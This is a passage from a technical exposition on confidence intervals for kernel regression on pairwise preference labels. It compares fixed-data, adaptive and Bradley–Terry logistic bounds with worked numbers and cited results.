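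Adaptive data break the step that takes a product of expectations. If the first label influences which option the system chooses next, the weight z_1 depends on η_1, so the factors are no longer independent. Such data need a larger multiplier.

### From one option to many

So far the interval covers only one option chosen in advance. To extend it to all options at once, we only need to change the noise term, because the bias bound involves no randomness and already holds for all of them.

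A union bound is enough to make the intervals hold for m options at once, even if the labels don't cover all of them. If each interval fails with probability at most δ/m, the probability that any of them fails is at most δ. The multiplier becomes B + (R/√λ)√(2 log(2m/δ)). With B = 1, R = ½, λ = 0.25 and δ = 0.05, it is 3.7 for one option, 5.6 for a thousand and 6.9 for a million.

A continuous range of options has infinitely many members, so the union bound needs a grid. For the squared exponential kernel, a function with norm at most B changes by no more than B‖x − x′‖/h between x and x′. With B = 1 and h = 0.5, about 50 grid points on the line from 0 to 1 put every option within 0.01 of a grid point, so the values of f at the two differ by at most 0.02. The multiplier for 50 points is 4.9. The proof must also limit how much the estimate μ_n changes between grid points. Vakili and colleagues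 do this by showing that, with high probability, the norm of μ_n is not much larger than B plus a term that grows roughly like √n. The grid must therefore become finer as n grows, but the multiplier depends only on the logarithm of the number of points, so for inputs with d coordinates the multiplier grows like √(d log n).

A grid can be a poor choice when there are many coordinates. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard upper bound on the number of grid points. For a cube with 32 coordinates and sides of length 1, at the same resolution of 0.01, this bound is about 10^78. The multiplier is then around 20, ignoring the corrections for gaps between grid points. The restaurant data of Pásztor and colleagues also have 32 coordinates, but they contain only 275 restaurants, and a union bound over those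 gives a multiplier of 5.3. If the system will only ever choose from a finite list, the confidence bound needs to cover only the items on that list.

For the data to count as fixed, the number of labels must also be set in advance. If a team keeps collecting labels until the interval clears some threshold, it has repeated chances to be misled by noise. Teutsch and colleagues handle this with another union bound, dividing δ among all possible values of n in shares proportional to 1/n². For one option after 1,000 labels, this raises the multiplier from 3.7 to 7.0.

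### How many labels the interval needs

With the values above, the multiplier for a single option is

β = 1 + (0.5/0.5)√(2 log 40) ≈ 3.7.

In the two-label example, the interval for the win rate of option 0 is 0.89 ± 1.66, or from −0.77 to 2.55. Every win rate lies between 0 and 1, so this interval doesn't rule out any possible value. For an option with repeated labels, the half-width first falls below ½ at 14 labels.

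The half-width for n labels on one option is β√(λ/(n + λ)), which reaches 0.05 at about 1,380 labels. Ridge regression isn't necessary here, because the average of the labels also estimates the win rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average of bounded variables, about 740 labels are enough for a half-width of 0.05.

Most of the gap comes from a crude step in the proof, which replaces both ‖d‖ and √λ‖z‖ by σ_n. Their squares add up to σ_n², so they cannot both be that large. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the sum gives a smaller multiplier, √(B² + (2R²/λ) log(2/δ)), at no cost. Here it is 2.9, and the number of labels falls to about 840. Teutsch and colleagues avoid the loss altogether by keeping the two parts separate. Their half-width without the grid correction is

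B‖d‖ + R‖z‖√(2 log(2/δ)).

For repeated labels on one option, ‖d‖ = λ/(n + λ), which shrinks much faster than the noise term, and about 750 labels suffice.

| Method | Labels for a half-width of 0.05 |
|---|---|
| β σ_n with β = 3.7 | 1,380 |
| β σ_n with the combined multiplier 2.9 | 840 |
| Bias and noise kept separate | 750 |
| Hoeffding's inequality for the average | 740 |
| Normal approximation | 380 |

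The last row is the textbook 95% interval for a proportion when the win rate is near ½, where the interval is widest. Tuo and Zou derive a counterpart for ridge regression in *Asymptotic Theory for Linear Functionals of Kernel Ridge Regression*. They show that the estimate at a point is approximately normal for large n if the kernel's RKHS is equivalent to a Sobolev space, as it is for Matérn kernels. The resulting intervals are about half as wide as the guaranteed ones, but the theory is asymptotic and doesn't say how large n must be to guarantee 95% coverage.

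Knowing that the labels have low variance also helps, and Teutsch and colleagues give a version for bounded noise that uses a known limit on the variance. If every labelled option wins at least 95% of the time, the variance is at most 0.0475, and about 240 labels are enough for a half-width of 0.05. But we need to know the limit beforehand, and a single option in the data with a win rate near ½ raises it back to about ¼.

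### What similar options contribute

If ridge regression can only match a simple average on one option, its advantage must come from using labels on other options. Suppose a language model has produced 100 close paraphrases of one answer, and every pair has similarity 0.99. With B = 1, any two win rates differ by at most √(2 − 2 × 0.99) ≈ 0.14. The table compares the number of labels needed per paraphrase when the system analyses each one separately and when it analyses all 100 together, using the multiplier 3.7 in both cases.

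| Half-width | Labels per paraphrase, separately | Labels per paraphrase, together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 21 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 86 | 62 |
| 0.05 | 1,380 | 1,360 |

At low precision, 100 labels are enough where 2,100 would otherwise be needed. A paraphrase that nobody has judged gets an interval with a half-width of 0.42, almost as narrow as the others, whereas an analysis of that paraphrase alone would have no data.

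The saving almost disappears at high precision. Labels on the other paraphrases establish the group's average, but the norm bound still allows two members to differ by up to 0.14, and only a member's own labels can determine its value. A half-width of 0.05 requires resolving those differences. Sharing information is therefore most useful for roughly sorting many options with few labels, as is usual in preference learning, where most answers receive one label or none. It is much less useful for choosing between two near-identical answers at the top of the list.

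The saving also depends on whether the kernel measures similarity correctly. If one "paraphrase" omits a crucial "not", people may reject it every time, while the regression estimates a win rate for it close to that of the others.

### Choosing the penalty

The penalty λ affects the half-width in two opposing ways. A larger λ makes the estimate rely less on individual labels, which reduces the noise part of the multiplier. It also pulls the estimate further towards ½, which increases the bias and therefore σ_n. The best compromise depends on the data, as these half-widths for B = 1 show:

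| λ | One option with 1,000 labels | 100 paraphrases with one label each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.046 | 1.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.059 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.075 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.106 | 0.37 |

With 1,000 labels on one option, averaging removes most of the noise, so shrinkage only does harm. As λ approaches zero, the half-width approaches that of Hoeffding's inequality. For the paraphrases, a tiny λ makes the regression follow each paraphrase's single label and lose the benefit of the other 99. Values of λ between 1 and 2 work best for the paraphrases.

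The norm bound B also affects the choice of λ. *Improved Regret Analysis in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2025) sets λ proportional to 1/B² to get the best dependence of its regret guarantee on B. The formula for β suggests why, since its two terms are equal when λ = 2R² log(2/δ)/B², which is 1.8 for B = 1 and 0.07 for B = 5. A larger B allows a rougher function, so λ should be smaller to let the estimate follow the labels more closely.

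Neither β nor σ_n depends on the answers, so an analyst can compute the half-width for several values of λ and keep the smallest half-width for each option without weakening the guarantee. In *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise*, Lahr, Köhler and colleagues (2025) make different assumptions about the noise and also find that the best value differs from point to point.

Very small values of λ make the interval very wide away from the data, because R/√λ goes to infinity as λ goes to zero while σ_n does not go to zero at an option without labels. In the two-label example with λ = 0.0001, the half-width at the midpoint is 81. Keeping bias and noise separate reduces it to 1.6, which is still too wide to be useful for a win rate. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (2026) notes the same advantage of separate error terms under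 bounded noise, where the intervals also remain finite as the noise parameter goes to zero.

### When the noise is not independent

The proof assumes that the noise in each label is independent. Labels from the same person may violate this assumption. Someone who dislikes long answers will repeatedly reject them, and those errors do not average out over that person's labels. Suppose each person supplies 50 labels and the noise in any two of them has a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the average label is then 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 times as large as with independent noise, so a study needs about six times as many people, still at 50 labels each, for the same precision. Teutsch and colleagues extend their sub-Gaussian interval to correlated noise, but the analyst has to supply a bound on the correlations.

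Lahr and colleagues drop independence entirely. They assume only that the sum of the squared noise terms is at most some known number E. The half-width is again a multiplier times σ_n(x), but the multiplier now depends on the labels:

β² = B² + E/λ − wᵀ(K_n + λI)⁻¹w.

The subtracted term is large when the labels are hard to explain with a smooth function and little noise. Fitting such labels uses up more of the assumed limits on norm and noise, so the function can deviate less from the estimate at x. With the best λ at each x, the interval is the narrowest that these assumptions allow.

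For preference labels, that interval is still too wide. Suppose people judge a large group of nearly identical answers, which win 70% of their comparisons. A natural choice for E is n/4, because each noise term has variance at most ¼. A common win rate p is then consistent with the data if the squared differences between the raw labels and p add up to at most n/4, which holds for every p between 0.5 and 0.9. This range is the same for a hundred labels as for a million, because a limit on the total noise allows all the errors to point in the same direction. By contrast, Hoeffding's inequality with 1,000 independent labels gives a range from about 0.66 to 0.74.

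*Robust Error Bounds for Vector-Valued Kernel Ridge Regression* (2026) also works with bounded noise and extends the error bounds to functions with several outputs. It suggests estimating the norm bound and the noise bounds conservatively from historical data, and shows that larger values widen the intervals. For preference labels, only the norm bound has to be estimated, since R = ½ always holds. If an analyst estimates B from earlier comparisons and sets it too low, the 95% guarantee no longer applies, however many labels the regression uses.

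## Intervals when each comparison depends on earlier answers

A system that chooses its comparisons well uses the answers it already has, dropping options that keep losing and comparing the leaders more often. Confidence intervals built from such adaptive data need a larger multiplier, which grows with the variety of options the data can cover.

### How earlier answers change the weights

Suppose an option has a true win rate of ½. The system asks about it once. If the option loses, the system moves on to other, unrelated options. If it wins, the system asks about it a second time. With λ = 0.25, three outcomes are possible:

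| Answers | Probability | Estimated win rate | Weight on the first label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | ½ | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Won, then lost | ¼ | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Won, then won | ¼ | 0.94 | 0.44 |

The estimate averages 0.41, although the true win rate is ½ and ridge regression shrinks estimates towards ½. The system collects a second label only when the first is lucky, so lucky first labels get diluted while unlucky ones keep their full influence. If the system always collected two labels, the estimate would average exactly ½.

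The weight z_1 on the first label is 0.80 when its noise η_1 is −½ and 0.44 when η_1 is ½. The fixed-data proof assumes that the weights do not depend on the noise. The resulting error is small compared with the width of the interval. With many options, however, a system can choose comparisons that make such errors add up, and a guarantee for adaptive data has to cover the worst way of choosing them.

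### A bound on the noise in all directions

The bias is still at most Bσ_n(x), because that part of the proof holds for any set of points, however the system chose them. Only the noise needs a new argument. Let η be the column of noise terms η_1, …, η_n. The noise part of the error at x is k_n(x)ᵀ(K_n + λI)⁻¹η, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality separates x from the noise:

|k_n(x)ᵀ(K_n + λI)⁻¹η| ≤ (σ_n(x)/√λ) · N_n, where N_n² = ηᵀK_n(K_n + λI)⁻¹η.

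When K_n is invertible, we can check this by writing the left side as a product of two vectors, the second of length N_n. The squared length of the first is k_nᵀ[K_n⁻¹ − (K_n + λI)⁻¹]k_n/λ, which is at most σ_n²(x)/λ because k_nᵀK_n⁻¹k_n ≤ k(x, x).

N_n measures the total noise in all the directions the data cover. Because N_n does not depend on x, a bound on it gives an interval for every option at once. Statisticians call such a bound self-normalised because the matrix that scales the noise comes from the same data as the noise.

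The proof can be told as a story about gambling. A gambler starts with a fortune of 1 and bets on the noise in each label, using a fixed function g to set the bets. After n labels the fortune is

M_n(g) = exp(Σ_i [g(x_i)η_i − R²g(x_i)²/2]).

Once the system has chosen x_i, g(x_i) is a known number, even before anyone answers. Since the noise is sub-Gaussian with constant R, the next label multiplies the fortune by a factor whose expected value is at most 1. A process that never grows on average in this way is called a supermartingale. x_i can depend on all earlier answers in any way, provided that the noise in label i still has mean zero and the same R. Win rates with freshly drawn opponents meet this condition.

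Nobody knows in advance which g would win the most against the noise. The proof therefore divides the initial stake among many gamblers, whose functions g come from a Gaussian process with covariance k/(λR²). A Gaussian integral gives their combined fortune:

M_n = det(I + K_n/λ)^(−1/2) · exp(N_n²/(2R²)).

Ville's inequality states that a non-negative supermartingale starting at 1 has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, it follows that for all n

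N_n² ≤ R²(log det(I + K_n/λ) + 2 log(1/δ)).

The information gain γ_n is the largest possible value of ½ log det(I + K_n/λ), so the multiplier is

β_n = B + (R/√λ)√(2γ_n + 2 log(1/δ)).

The interval holds for all options and all n together. It needs no grid, and a team may stop collecting labels whenever it likes.

Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári proved the bound for finitely many coordinates in 2011. An RKHS can have infinitely many, which makes the mixture of gamblers harder to define. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, handled this with a mixture over both functions and sequences of numbers. Durand, Maillard and Pineau (2017), in *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization*, proved the form above for any fixed λ. Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023) point out in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* that Abbasi-Yadkori's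 2013 thesis already contained an essentially equivalent result, which had been overlooked in central papers on the subject. They also give a shorter proof that applies the finite-dimensional bound to the first N coordinates and lets N go to infinity.

### What the information gain counts

If K_n has eigenvalues e_1, …, e_n, then

½ log det(I + K_n/λ) = ½ Σ_j log(1 + e_j/λ).

Each eigenvalue measures how much the data reveal about one independent pattern in the function. A pattern with e_j far below λ adds almost nothing to the information gain, while a well-explored pattern adds half the logarithm of e_j/λ. The gain is therefore roughly a count of the patterns that the data distinguish from noise, each weighted logarithmically.

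Another way to write the same quantity shows what each label adds:

½ Σ_i log(1 + σ_{i−1}²(x_i)/λ).

With λ = 0.25, the first label on an option unlike any other adds 0.80, while the hundredth on that option adds only 0.005.

The proof also holds with the information gain of the points the system chose, so an analyst does not need the maximum γ_n. The table gives this realised gain and the multiplier for B = 1, R = ½, λ = 0.25 and δ = 0.05. All the examples below use these values unless stated otherwise.

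| Labels | Information gain | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 on one option | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| One on each of 100 close paraphrases | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 100 on each of 10 unrelated options | 30 | 9.1 |
| One on each of 100 unrelated options | 80 | 13.9 |
| One on each of 1,000 unrelated options | 805 | 41.2 |

A hundred paraphrases with similarity 0.99 count as little more than one option. In the first row, the multiplier is 4.8, smaller than the 7.0 from the earlier union bound over stopping times for the same 1,000 labels. So a team that studies a single option but wants to be able to stop early should use the self-normalised interval, even though its query points are fixed.

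### What adaptivity costs

The next table compares multipliers for fixed and adaptive data. Its last column gives how many labels on one option are needed to bring the half-width down to 0.05, holding the information gain at the stated value.

| Data | Multiplier | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, one option | 3.7 | 1,380 |
| Fixed, 1,000 options | 5.6 | 3,140 |
| Fixed, a million options | 6.9 | 4,780 |
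| Adaptive, γ_n = 10 | 6.1 | 3,720 |
| Adaptive, γ_n = 100 | 15.4 | 23,600 |

At γ_n = 10, adaptivity widens the interval little, and the adaptive interval is narrower than the fixed-data interval for a million options. At γ_n = 100, the adaptive interval needs about 7.5 times as many labels as the fixed-data interval for 1,000 options. With flexible kernels, γ_n can reach such values quickly as the number of coordinates grows.

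Published multipliers are easy to misapply. Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem has

B + R√(2(γ_n + 1 + log(1/δ))),

with λ = 1 + 2/T, where T is the planned number of rounds. The extra 1 comes from the 2/T in the penalty, which adds at most ½T log(1 + 2/T) ≤ 1 to the information gain. The formula has no factor 1/√λ because λ is close to 1. Someone who used it with λ = 0.25 and γ_n = 10 would get a multiplier of 3.6 instead of 6.1, and intervals about 40% too narrow.

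Mehta and colleagues print the multiplier in two slightly different forms. The form in the theorem is safer to use, and it multiplies all three terms under the square root by 2. Doubling only γ_n would make the noise term 7% too small at γ_n = 10 and 1% too small at γ_n = 100, so that mistake matters much less than using the wrong λ.

### Narrower intervals from the same argument

As with fixed data, the root of a sum of squares can replace the sum of bias and noise in the multiplier. The simplest bound that Flynn and Reeb (2024) derive in *Tighter Confidence Bounds for Sequential Kernel Regression* amounts to this:

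√(B² + (R²/λ)(2γ_n + 2 log(1/δ))).

At γ_n = 10, this lowers the multiplier from 6.1 to 5.2 when B = 1 and from 10.1 to 7.1 when B = 5.

Their sharper bound also uses the observed labels. The upper end of the interval at x is the largest value at x of any function that has norm at most B and lies within a certain distance of the labels at the data points. Computing it exactly requires an optimisation with n + 1 unknowns, which took more than 15 seconds per step after 200 labels. An equivalent form needs only a search over one number, the penalty. Trying five values takes a little under five times as long as the simple formula and gives an interval nearly as narrow as the exact one.

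Flynn and Reeb proved that even their simple bound is always narrower than those of Abbasi-Yadkori and of Chowdhury and Gopalan. They also tested the effect on GP-UCB, an algorithm that always picks the option whose interval has the highest upper end, over 1,000 rounds on random functions with three coordinates and six kernel settings. With the five-value version, regret was between 24% and 48% of the regret with the better of the two older intervals. In the easiest setting, it was 32, compared with 137 and 314 for the older intervals. These experiments used Gaussian noise and the true value of B. A loose B can harm performance, but a loose bound on the noise seems to matter little.

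A different improvement would use the low variance of one-sided comparisons. The label of an option that wins 99% of the time has variance 0.0099, but setting R = ½ treats it like a fair coin toss. Bernstein-type bounds instead weight each label according to its variance. Metelli, Drago and Mussi (2025), in *Generalized Kernelized Bandits*, proved one that does not depend on the number of coordinates. Earlier bounds either depended on that number or did not weight labels this way.

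The constants are large, however. The leading term contains √(146γ_n) where the ordinary bound has √(2γ_n), and it is multiplied by a further logarithmic factor. With 1,000 labels of equal variance, even this leading term is smaller than the ordinary one only when the variance is below about 0.0003, which means win rates above 99.97%.

*Bernstein-type dimension-free concentration for self-normalised martingales* (2025) derives a regret bound for labels whose win probability is a logistic function of an unknown score between −b and b. The bound has a term that grows with √n and depends on the label variance at the best option, and a second term that contains a factor e^b but not √n. This improves on guarantees in which the exponential factor multiplies the whole bound. However, the second term has a constant of 64e^b, or about 9,500 for b = 5, so it dominates until there are a great many labels.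 The result is more useful for understanding how guarantees scale than for computing intervals today.

### Is the information gain really necessary?

The fixed-data multiplier grows like √(d log n) for inputs with d coordinates, while the adaptive one grows like √γ_n. In *Open Problem*, Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi (2021) asked whether this gap was unavoidable or came from a weak proof. They expected that a better proof could replace γ_n with something close to d log n.

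The standard analysis bounds the regret of GP-UCB by roughly β_n√(nγ_n), which becomes γ_n√n with the adaptive multiplier. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 on four-dimensional inputs, γ_n grows like n^0.57, so the bound grows like n^1.07. This bound is uninformative because even choosing the worst option every time gives regret that grows only in proportion to n.

Whitehouse and colleagues restored the guarantee while keeping γ_n by letting the penalty λ grow with the planned number of rounds, at a rate that depends on the kernel's smoothness. With a larger penalty, weakly explored directions add little to γ_n. In the Matérn example, λ grows like n^0.36 and the regret bound like n^0.86, so the average loss per round now goes to zero. A larger penalty also helps with small samples. For the 100 paraphrases with one label each, raising λ from 0.25 to 1 reduces the half-width of the adaptive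 interval from 0.55 to 0.38.

The penalty λ needs more care than with fixed data, where an analyst can try several values and keep the narrowest interval. With adaptive data, earlier answers affect which options are compared, so σ_n depends on those answers, and a λ chosen to narrow the interval would too. Durand and colleagues allow the system to tune λ on past data if it computes the information gain at a lower bound on λ.

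In 2023 Tor Lattimore proved that the √γ_n term is unavoidable in a continuous-time version of the problem. As Hu and Simchi-Levi explain, his bound concerned a direction that did not correspond to any actual option, on a domain that grew with n. The version with separate labels remained unproved, although several papers treated the question as closed. Hu and Simchi-Levi settled that version in November 2026 by constructing a case in which the noise term is that large.

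Each option in the construction has a coordinate a between −1 and 1 and a coordinate b that gives a position on a circle. The kernel is the sum of a linear kernel in a and a periodic Sobolev kernel in b, which generates functions of limited smoothness on the circle. The true function is −Ba. The system visits evenly spaced positions on the circle in a fixed order and repeats the tour 20 times. At each visit it sets a using the past residuals, which are the differences between earlier labels and the true function and so equal the earlier noise exactly.

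Suppose the noise at some position was positive on the first tour. The regression raises its estimate for that position, and when the system returns there, it tends to choose a negative a. The new label is low relative to the raised estimate, and fitting a low label at a negative a makes the estimated function increase with a. After negative noise, both signs are reversed and the effect is the same. These errors push the estimated slope in the same direction at every position, whereas with fixed data they would largely cancel. Ridge regression also shrinks the true slope of −B towards zero, which adds to the error.

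Hu and Simchi-Levi proved that, for large enough n, the error at one option fixed in advance is at least a constant times

(B + (R/√λ)√γ_n) · σ_n

with probability at least 6/11. An interval with a much smaller multiplier would therefore miss the truth more than half the time in this case, whatever its stated confidence. Since the existing upper bound has the same form, it is optimal up to constants for this kernel. At one level of smoothness, γ_n grows like √n and the multiplier like n^(1/4). Going from 100 labels to a million then makes the noise term ten times as large, while the conjectured logarithmic growth would not even have doubled it.

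The result rules out a better multiplier that works for every kernel and every way of choosing options. It leaves open whether a Matérn or squared exponential kernel alone can produce the same error, because the construction relies on steering the linear part. The construction also uses knowledge of the true function to choose options that mislead the regression. A real algorithm such as GP-UCB does not choose options this way, so an analysis specific to it might still justify narrower intervals. The lower bound also assumes Gaussian noise, so it does not directly cover labels that are only wins and losses. Until someone proves more for a particular kernel or algorithm, the multiplier with γ_n is the one with a guarantee.

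### Separating the choice of options from the measurement

The γ_n term arises because the same noise affects both the choice of options and the estimate. A system can avoid it by choosing options without using the answers that go into the estimate.

One way is to collect labels in batches. Within a batch, the system chooses options without using that batch's labels, for example by always taking the option with the largest σ_n. It then uses the labels to discard options that are clearly worse than the best, and starts a new batch. Vakili and colleagues credit Li and Scarlett with observing that the fixed-data interval is valid within each batch if the regression uses only that batch's labels. Older labels must be excluded because they influenced which options remain, so their noise is no longer independent of the new query points. Kayal and colleagues' MR-LPF algorithm applies this approach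 to preferences.

Restarting discards only about half of all labels if each batch is twice as large as the one before. With 1,000 options and an equal share of δ for each of ten batches, the multiplier is 6.1. Reaching a half-width of 0.05 for one option then takes about 3,700 labels in the last batch, or 7,400 in all if the earlier batches treated that option in the same way. The adaptive interval requires 23,600 labels at γ_n = 100 but only 3,720 at γ_n = 10, so batching reduces the number of labels needed only when the information gain is large.

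Batches also prevent the system from reacting to each answer. Takeno, Iwazaki and Takeuchi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for UCB-Style Gaussian Process Bandits via Data Thinning*, keep this ability by splitting every observation in two. For each observation y, a computer draws artificial Gaussian noise ξ with the same variance as the real noise and forms y + ξ and y − ξ. The noise in the two copies has covariance

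Var(real noise) − Var(ξ) = 0,

and for jointly Gaussian variables zero covariance implies independence. The system uses the first copy to choose options and the second to compute the final interval. Given the chosen options, the noise in the second copy behaves as it would with fixed data, so the smaller multiplier applies. In return, each copy has twice the original variance.

Takeno and colleagues tested several algorithms on a grid of 4,096 options. When prior knowledge indicated a promising region, algorithms that used past answers to choose the next option clearly beat those that relied on uncertainty alone. Ordinary GP-UCB, which does not use thinning, was among the better algorithms, so the experiment supports adaptive choice more than thinning. On functions without such prior knowledge, GP-UCB found similarly good options with or without thinning, and so did a non-adaptive method.

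This form of thinning does not work for preference labels. A label is 0 or 1, so the two copies always add up to 0 or 2. Given the first copy, the second can take only two values, so the copies are far from independent.

A simpler method from earlier work, which Takeno and colleagues mention, does apply here. The system requests two labels for each option it chooses, uses one to decide what to ask next, and reserves the other for computing the interval. For win rates, the two labels should come from different people and use separately drawn opponents, because a shared opponent would link the second label to the first, and so to the system's later choices.

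Holding labels back doubles the number of labels needed, just as thinning doubles the variance. With 1,000 options and a half-width of 0.05, one option needs about 6,280 labels in total, which is fewer than the ordinary adaptive interval needs once γ_n exceeds about 21.

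## Fitting the Bradley–Terry model directly with kernel logistic regression

The intervals so far are for win rates and require opponents to be drawn at random. If we assume the Bradley–Terry model, we can drop this requirement and estimate differences in reward from whatever comparisons we have. In the earlier example with rewards 0, 1 and 2, a regression on wins rated the worst and middle options as equal, because each won 27% of its comparisons with the next option up. The Bradley–Terry model takes the opponent into account, so a 27% chance of winning means a reward 1 lower than the opponent's, and the same comparisons place the best option 2 above the worst. Each comparison is also informative about both options in it.

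Labels are wins and losses, so predicting them is a classification problem, and Pásztor and colleagues also argue that treating it as regression wastes samples. Ridge regression doesn't keep predicted probabilities between 0 and 1, and it assumes that labels are equally noisy everywhere. Suppose the options are points on a line and all face the same opponent, and options 0 and 0.25 have won 50% and 95% of a great many comparisons. With a squared exponential kernel of length-scale 0.5, ridge regression on the wins gives option 0.5 a win probability of 121%. Fitting a reward function through the logistic curve, with the same kernel and data, gives 99.0%.

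### A kernel on pairs

Let q = (x, x′) stand for a pair of options and Δ(q) = r(x) − r(x′) for their difference in reward. By the reproducing property,

Δ(q) = ⟨r, φ_q⟩, where φ_q = k(·, x) − k(·, x′).

A pair therefore behaves like a single option whose kernel copy is φ_q. The similarity of two pairs is the inner product of their copies, and multiplying it out gives the dueling kernel:

k_D(q₁, q₂) = k(x₁, x₂) + k(x₁′, x₂′) − k(x₁, x₂′) − k(x₁′, x₂).

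Swapping the options in one pair reverses the kernel's sign, as it should, because a win for x is a loss for x′. The kernel of a pair with itself is 2 − 2k(x, x′) when k(x, x) = 1. This is zero if the two options are identical, so comparing an option with itself adds no information.

Adding the same constant to every reward leaves Δ unchanged, so many reward functions produce the same Δ. The norm of Δ under the dueling kernel is the smallest norm among these reward functions. Therefore ‖Δ‖ ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ B, and the bound B on the reward function's norm also applies to Δ. Pásztor and colleagues prove that the two norms are equal if the kernel's eigenfunctions average to zero, but the intervals require only the inequality, which holds for every kernel.

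### Fitting the differences

Kernel logistic regression chooses the function u on pairs that minimises

−Σ_i [y_i log ρ(u(q_i)) + (1 − y_i) log(1 − ρ(u(q_i)))] + (λ/2)‖u‖².

The sum is the negative log-likelihood of the labels under Bradley–Terry. It is also the usual training loss for reward models in language model training, although those models use neural networks instead of a kernel. Setting the gradient to zero shows what the minimiser Δ_n looks like:

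Δ_n(q) = Σ_i a_i k_D(q, q_i), where a_i = (y_i − ρ(Δ_n(q_i)))/λ.

The weight on each comparison is the gap between the label and its fitted probability, divided by λ, so upsets influence the fit much more than expected results do. The fitted probabilities depend on the weights, so the weights have no closed-form solution. Newton's method finds them by solving a series of weighted ridge regressions, each of which takes about as much computation as an ordinary one.

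Suppose option 0 beats option 1 once, with the kernel above and λ = 1. The pair's kernel with itself is 2 − 2 × 0.135 ≈ 1.73, so the weight a satisfies a = 1 − ρ(1.73a), which gives a ≈ 0.35. The estimated reward difference is 0.61, which gives option 0 a 65% probability of beating option 1. The pair (0, 0.5) has similarity 0.86 to the observed pair, so its estimated difference is 0.30 and option 0 has a 58% probability of winning, even though nobody has judged option 0.5.

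When Pásztor et al. and Kayal et al. (in their paper on MR-LPF) write the problem in terms of the weights, they print the penalty as (λ/2)Σa_i². The squared norm is actually aᵀK_n a, where K_n now holds the dueling-kernel similarities. Implementing the printed penalty gives a different estimator, to which their proofs don't apply.

### How κ gets into the width

The posterior deviation keeps its ridge form, with the dueling kernel in place of k and λκ in place of λ:

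σ_n²(q) = k_D(q, q) − k_n(q)ᵀ(K_n + λκI)⁻¹k_n(q).

The more sharply the loss curves around its minimum, the more precisely the labels determine the estimate. In ridge regression every label adds the same curvature, but in logistic regression comparison i adds curvature proportional to the slope of the link function at Δ(q_i). This slope may be as small as 1/κ. Using this smallest slope for every comparison is equivalent to multiplying the penalty by κ.

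With rewards in [−5, 5], κ is about 22,028, so 22,028 comparisons count in the formula as much as one direct observation of the difference would in ridge regression with penalty λ. Pásztor and colleagues define κ in a warm-up problem with single options, where the argument of the link function goes up to B, but for pairs it can go up to 2B. Reusing the first definition with B = 5 would give κ ≈ 150 and intervals far narrower than the proof allows.

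### An interval for adaptive data

The proof by Pásztor and colleagues works with the gradient of the loss, since the estimate has no formula to analyse. Write e = Δ_n − Δ for the error and η_i for the noise in label i. Since the gradient is zero at Δ_n, substituting y_i = ρ(Δ(q_i)) + η_i gives

Σ_i [ρ(Δ_n(q_i)) − ρ(Δ(q_i))]φ_i + λe = Σ_i η_i φ_i − λΔ,

where φ_i is the kernel copy of pair q_i. The noise now appears in a plain sum, multiplied only by quantities that the system knew before it saw the label. This is what the self-normalised bound for adaptive data requires.

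By the mean value theorem, each bracket equals s_i e(q_i), where s_i is the average slope of the link function between the true and the fitted difference. Taking the inner product of both sides with e gives

Σ_i s_i e(q_i)² + λ‖e‖² = Σ_i η_i e(q_i) − λ⟨Δ, e⟩.

Define the size of the error by ‖e‖_V² = Σ_i e(q_i)² + λκ‖e‖². Every s_i is at least 1/κ, so the left side is at least ‖e‖_V²/κ. On the right, the self-normalised bound with R = ½ limits the noise term to ‖e‖_V · ½√(2γ_n + 2 log(1/δ)), and the other term is at most ‖e‖_V · B√(λ/κ). Dividing by ‖e‖_V and multiplying by κ bounds the size of the error. A last use of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |e(q)| ≤ ‖e‖_V σ_n(q)/√(λκ), turns this into an interval for every pair:

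|Δ_n(q) − Δ(q)| ≤ [B + ½√(κ/λ)·√(2γ_n + 2 log(1/δ))] σ_n(q).

This has the same form as the adaptive interval for ridge regression, except that κ multiplies the penalty λ in both σ_n and the information gain γ_n, and √κ multiplies the noise term. For an interval on the win probability, we can multiply the right side by ¼, the largest slope of the logistic curve.

Pásztor and colleagues state a multiplier for the win probability that is four times as large as the one this argument gives. Their proof also covers estimates with norm above B, for which the slopes s_i could fall below 1/κ. It projects these estimates back to norm B, which doubles the multiplier. Making the bound hold around any function in the confidence set, instead of just the estimate, doubles it again. An analyst whose fitted function already has norm at most B needs neither factor.

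### Intervals for fixed data and from likelihood ratios

Kayal and colleagues remove γ_n for fixed data, as Vakili and colleagues did for ridge regression, but their interval covers only one pair chosen in advance. *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Wenjie Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a third kind of interval, which does not use σ_n. It keeps every function with norm at most B that fits the labels nearly as well as the best one. The interval for a pair runs from the smallest to the largest reward difference that these functions assign to the pair.

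| Interval for the win probability | Data | Holds for | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pásztor and colleagues | Adaptive | All pairs and all n | [B + ½√((2κ/λ)(γ_n + log(1/δ)))] σ_n |
| Kayal and colleagues | Fixed | One pair and one n | ¼[B + ½√((2κ/λ) log(2/δ))] σ_n |
| Wenjie Xu and colleagues | Adaptive | All pairs and all n | Set by the functions that remain plausible |

The fixed-data proof has a gap. It multiplies the noise in each label by a weight that it treats as fixed, but the weight depends on the slopes s_i. These slopes depend on the fitted function and therefore on the labels, even when the choice of pairs doesn't. The same step fails for adaptive data. The argument in the previous subsection avoids this step and applies to fixed data too, though γ_n makes its bound wider. The widening is small at first. With λ = 1 and κ = 22,028, a thousand comparisons give an information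 gain below 0.1, because the inflated penalty greatly reduces their effect.

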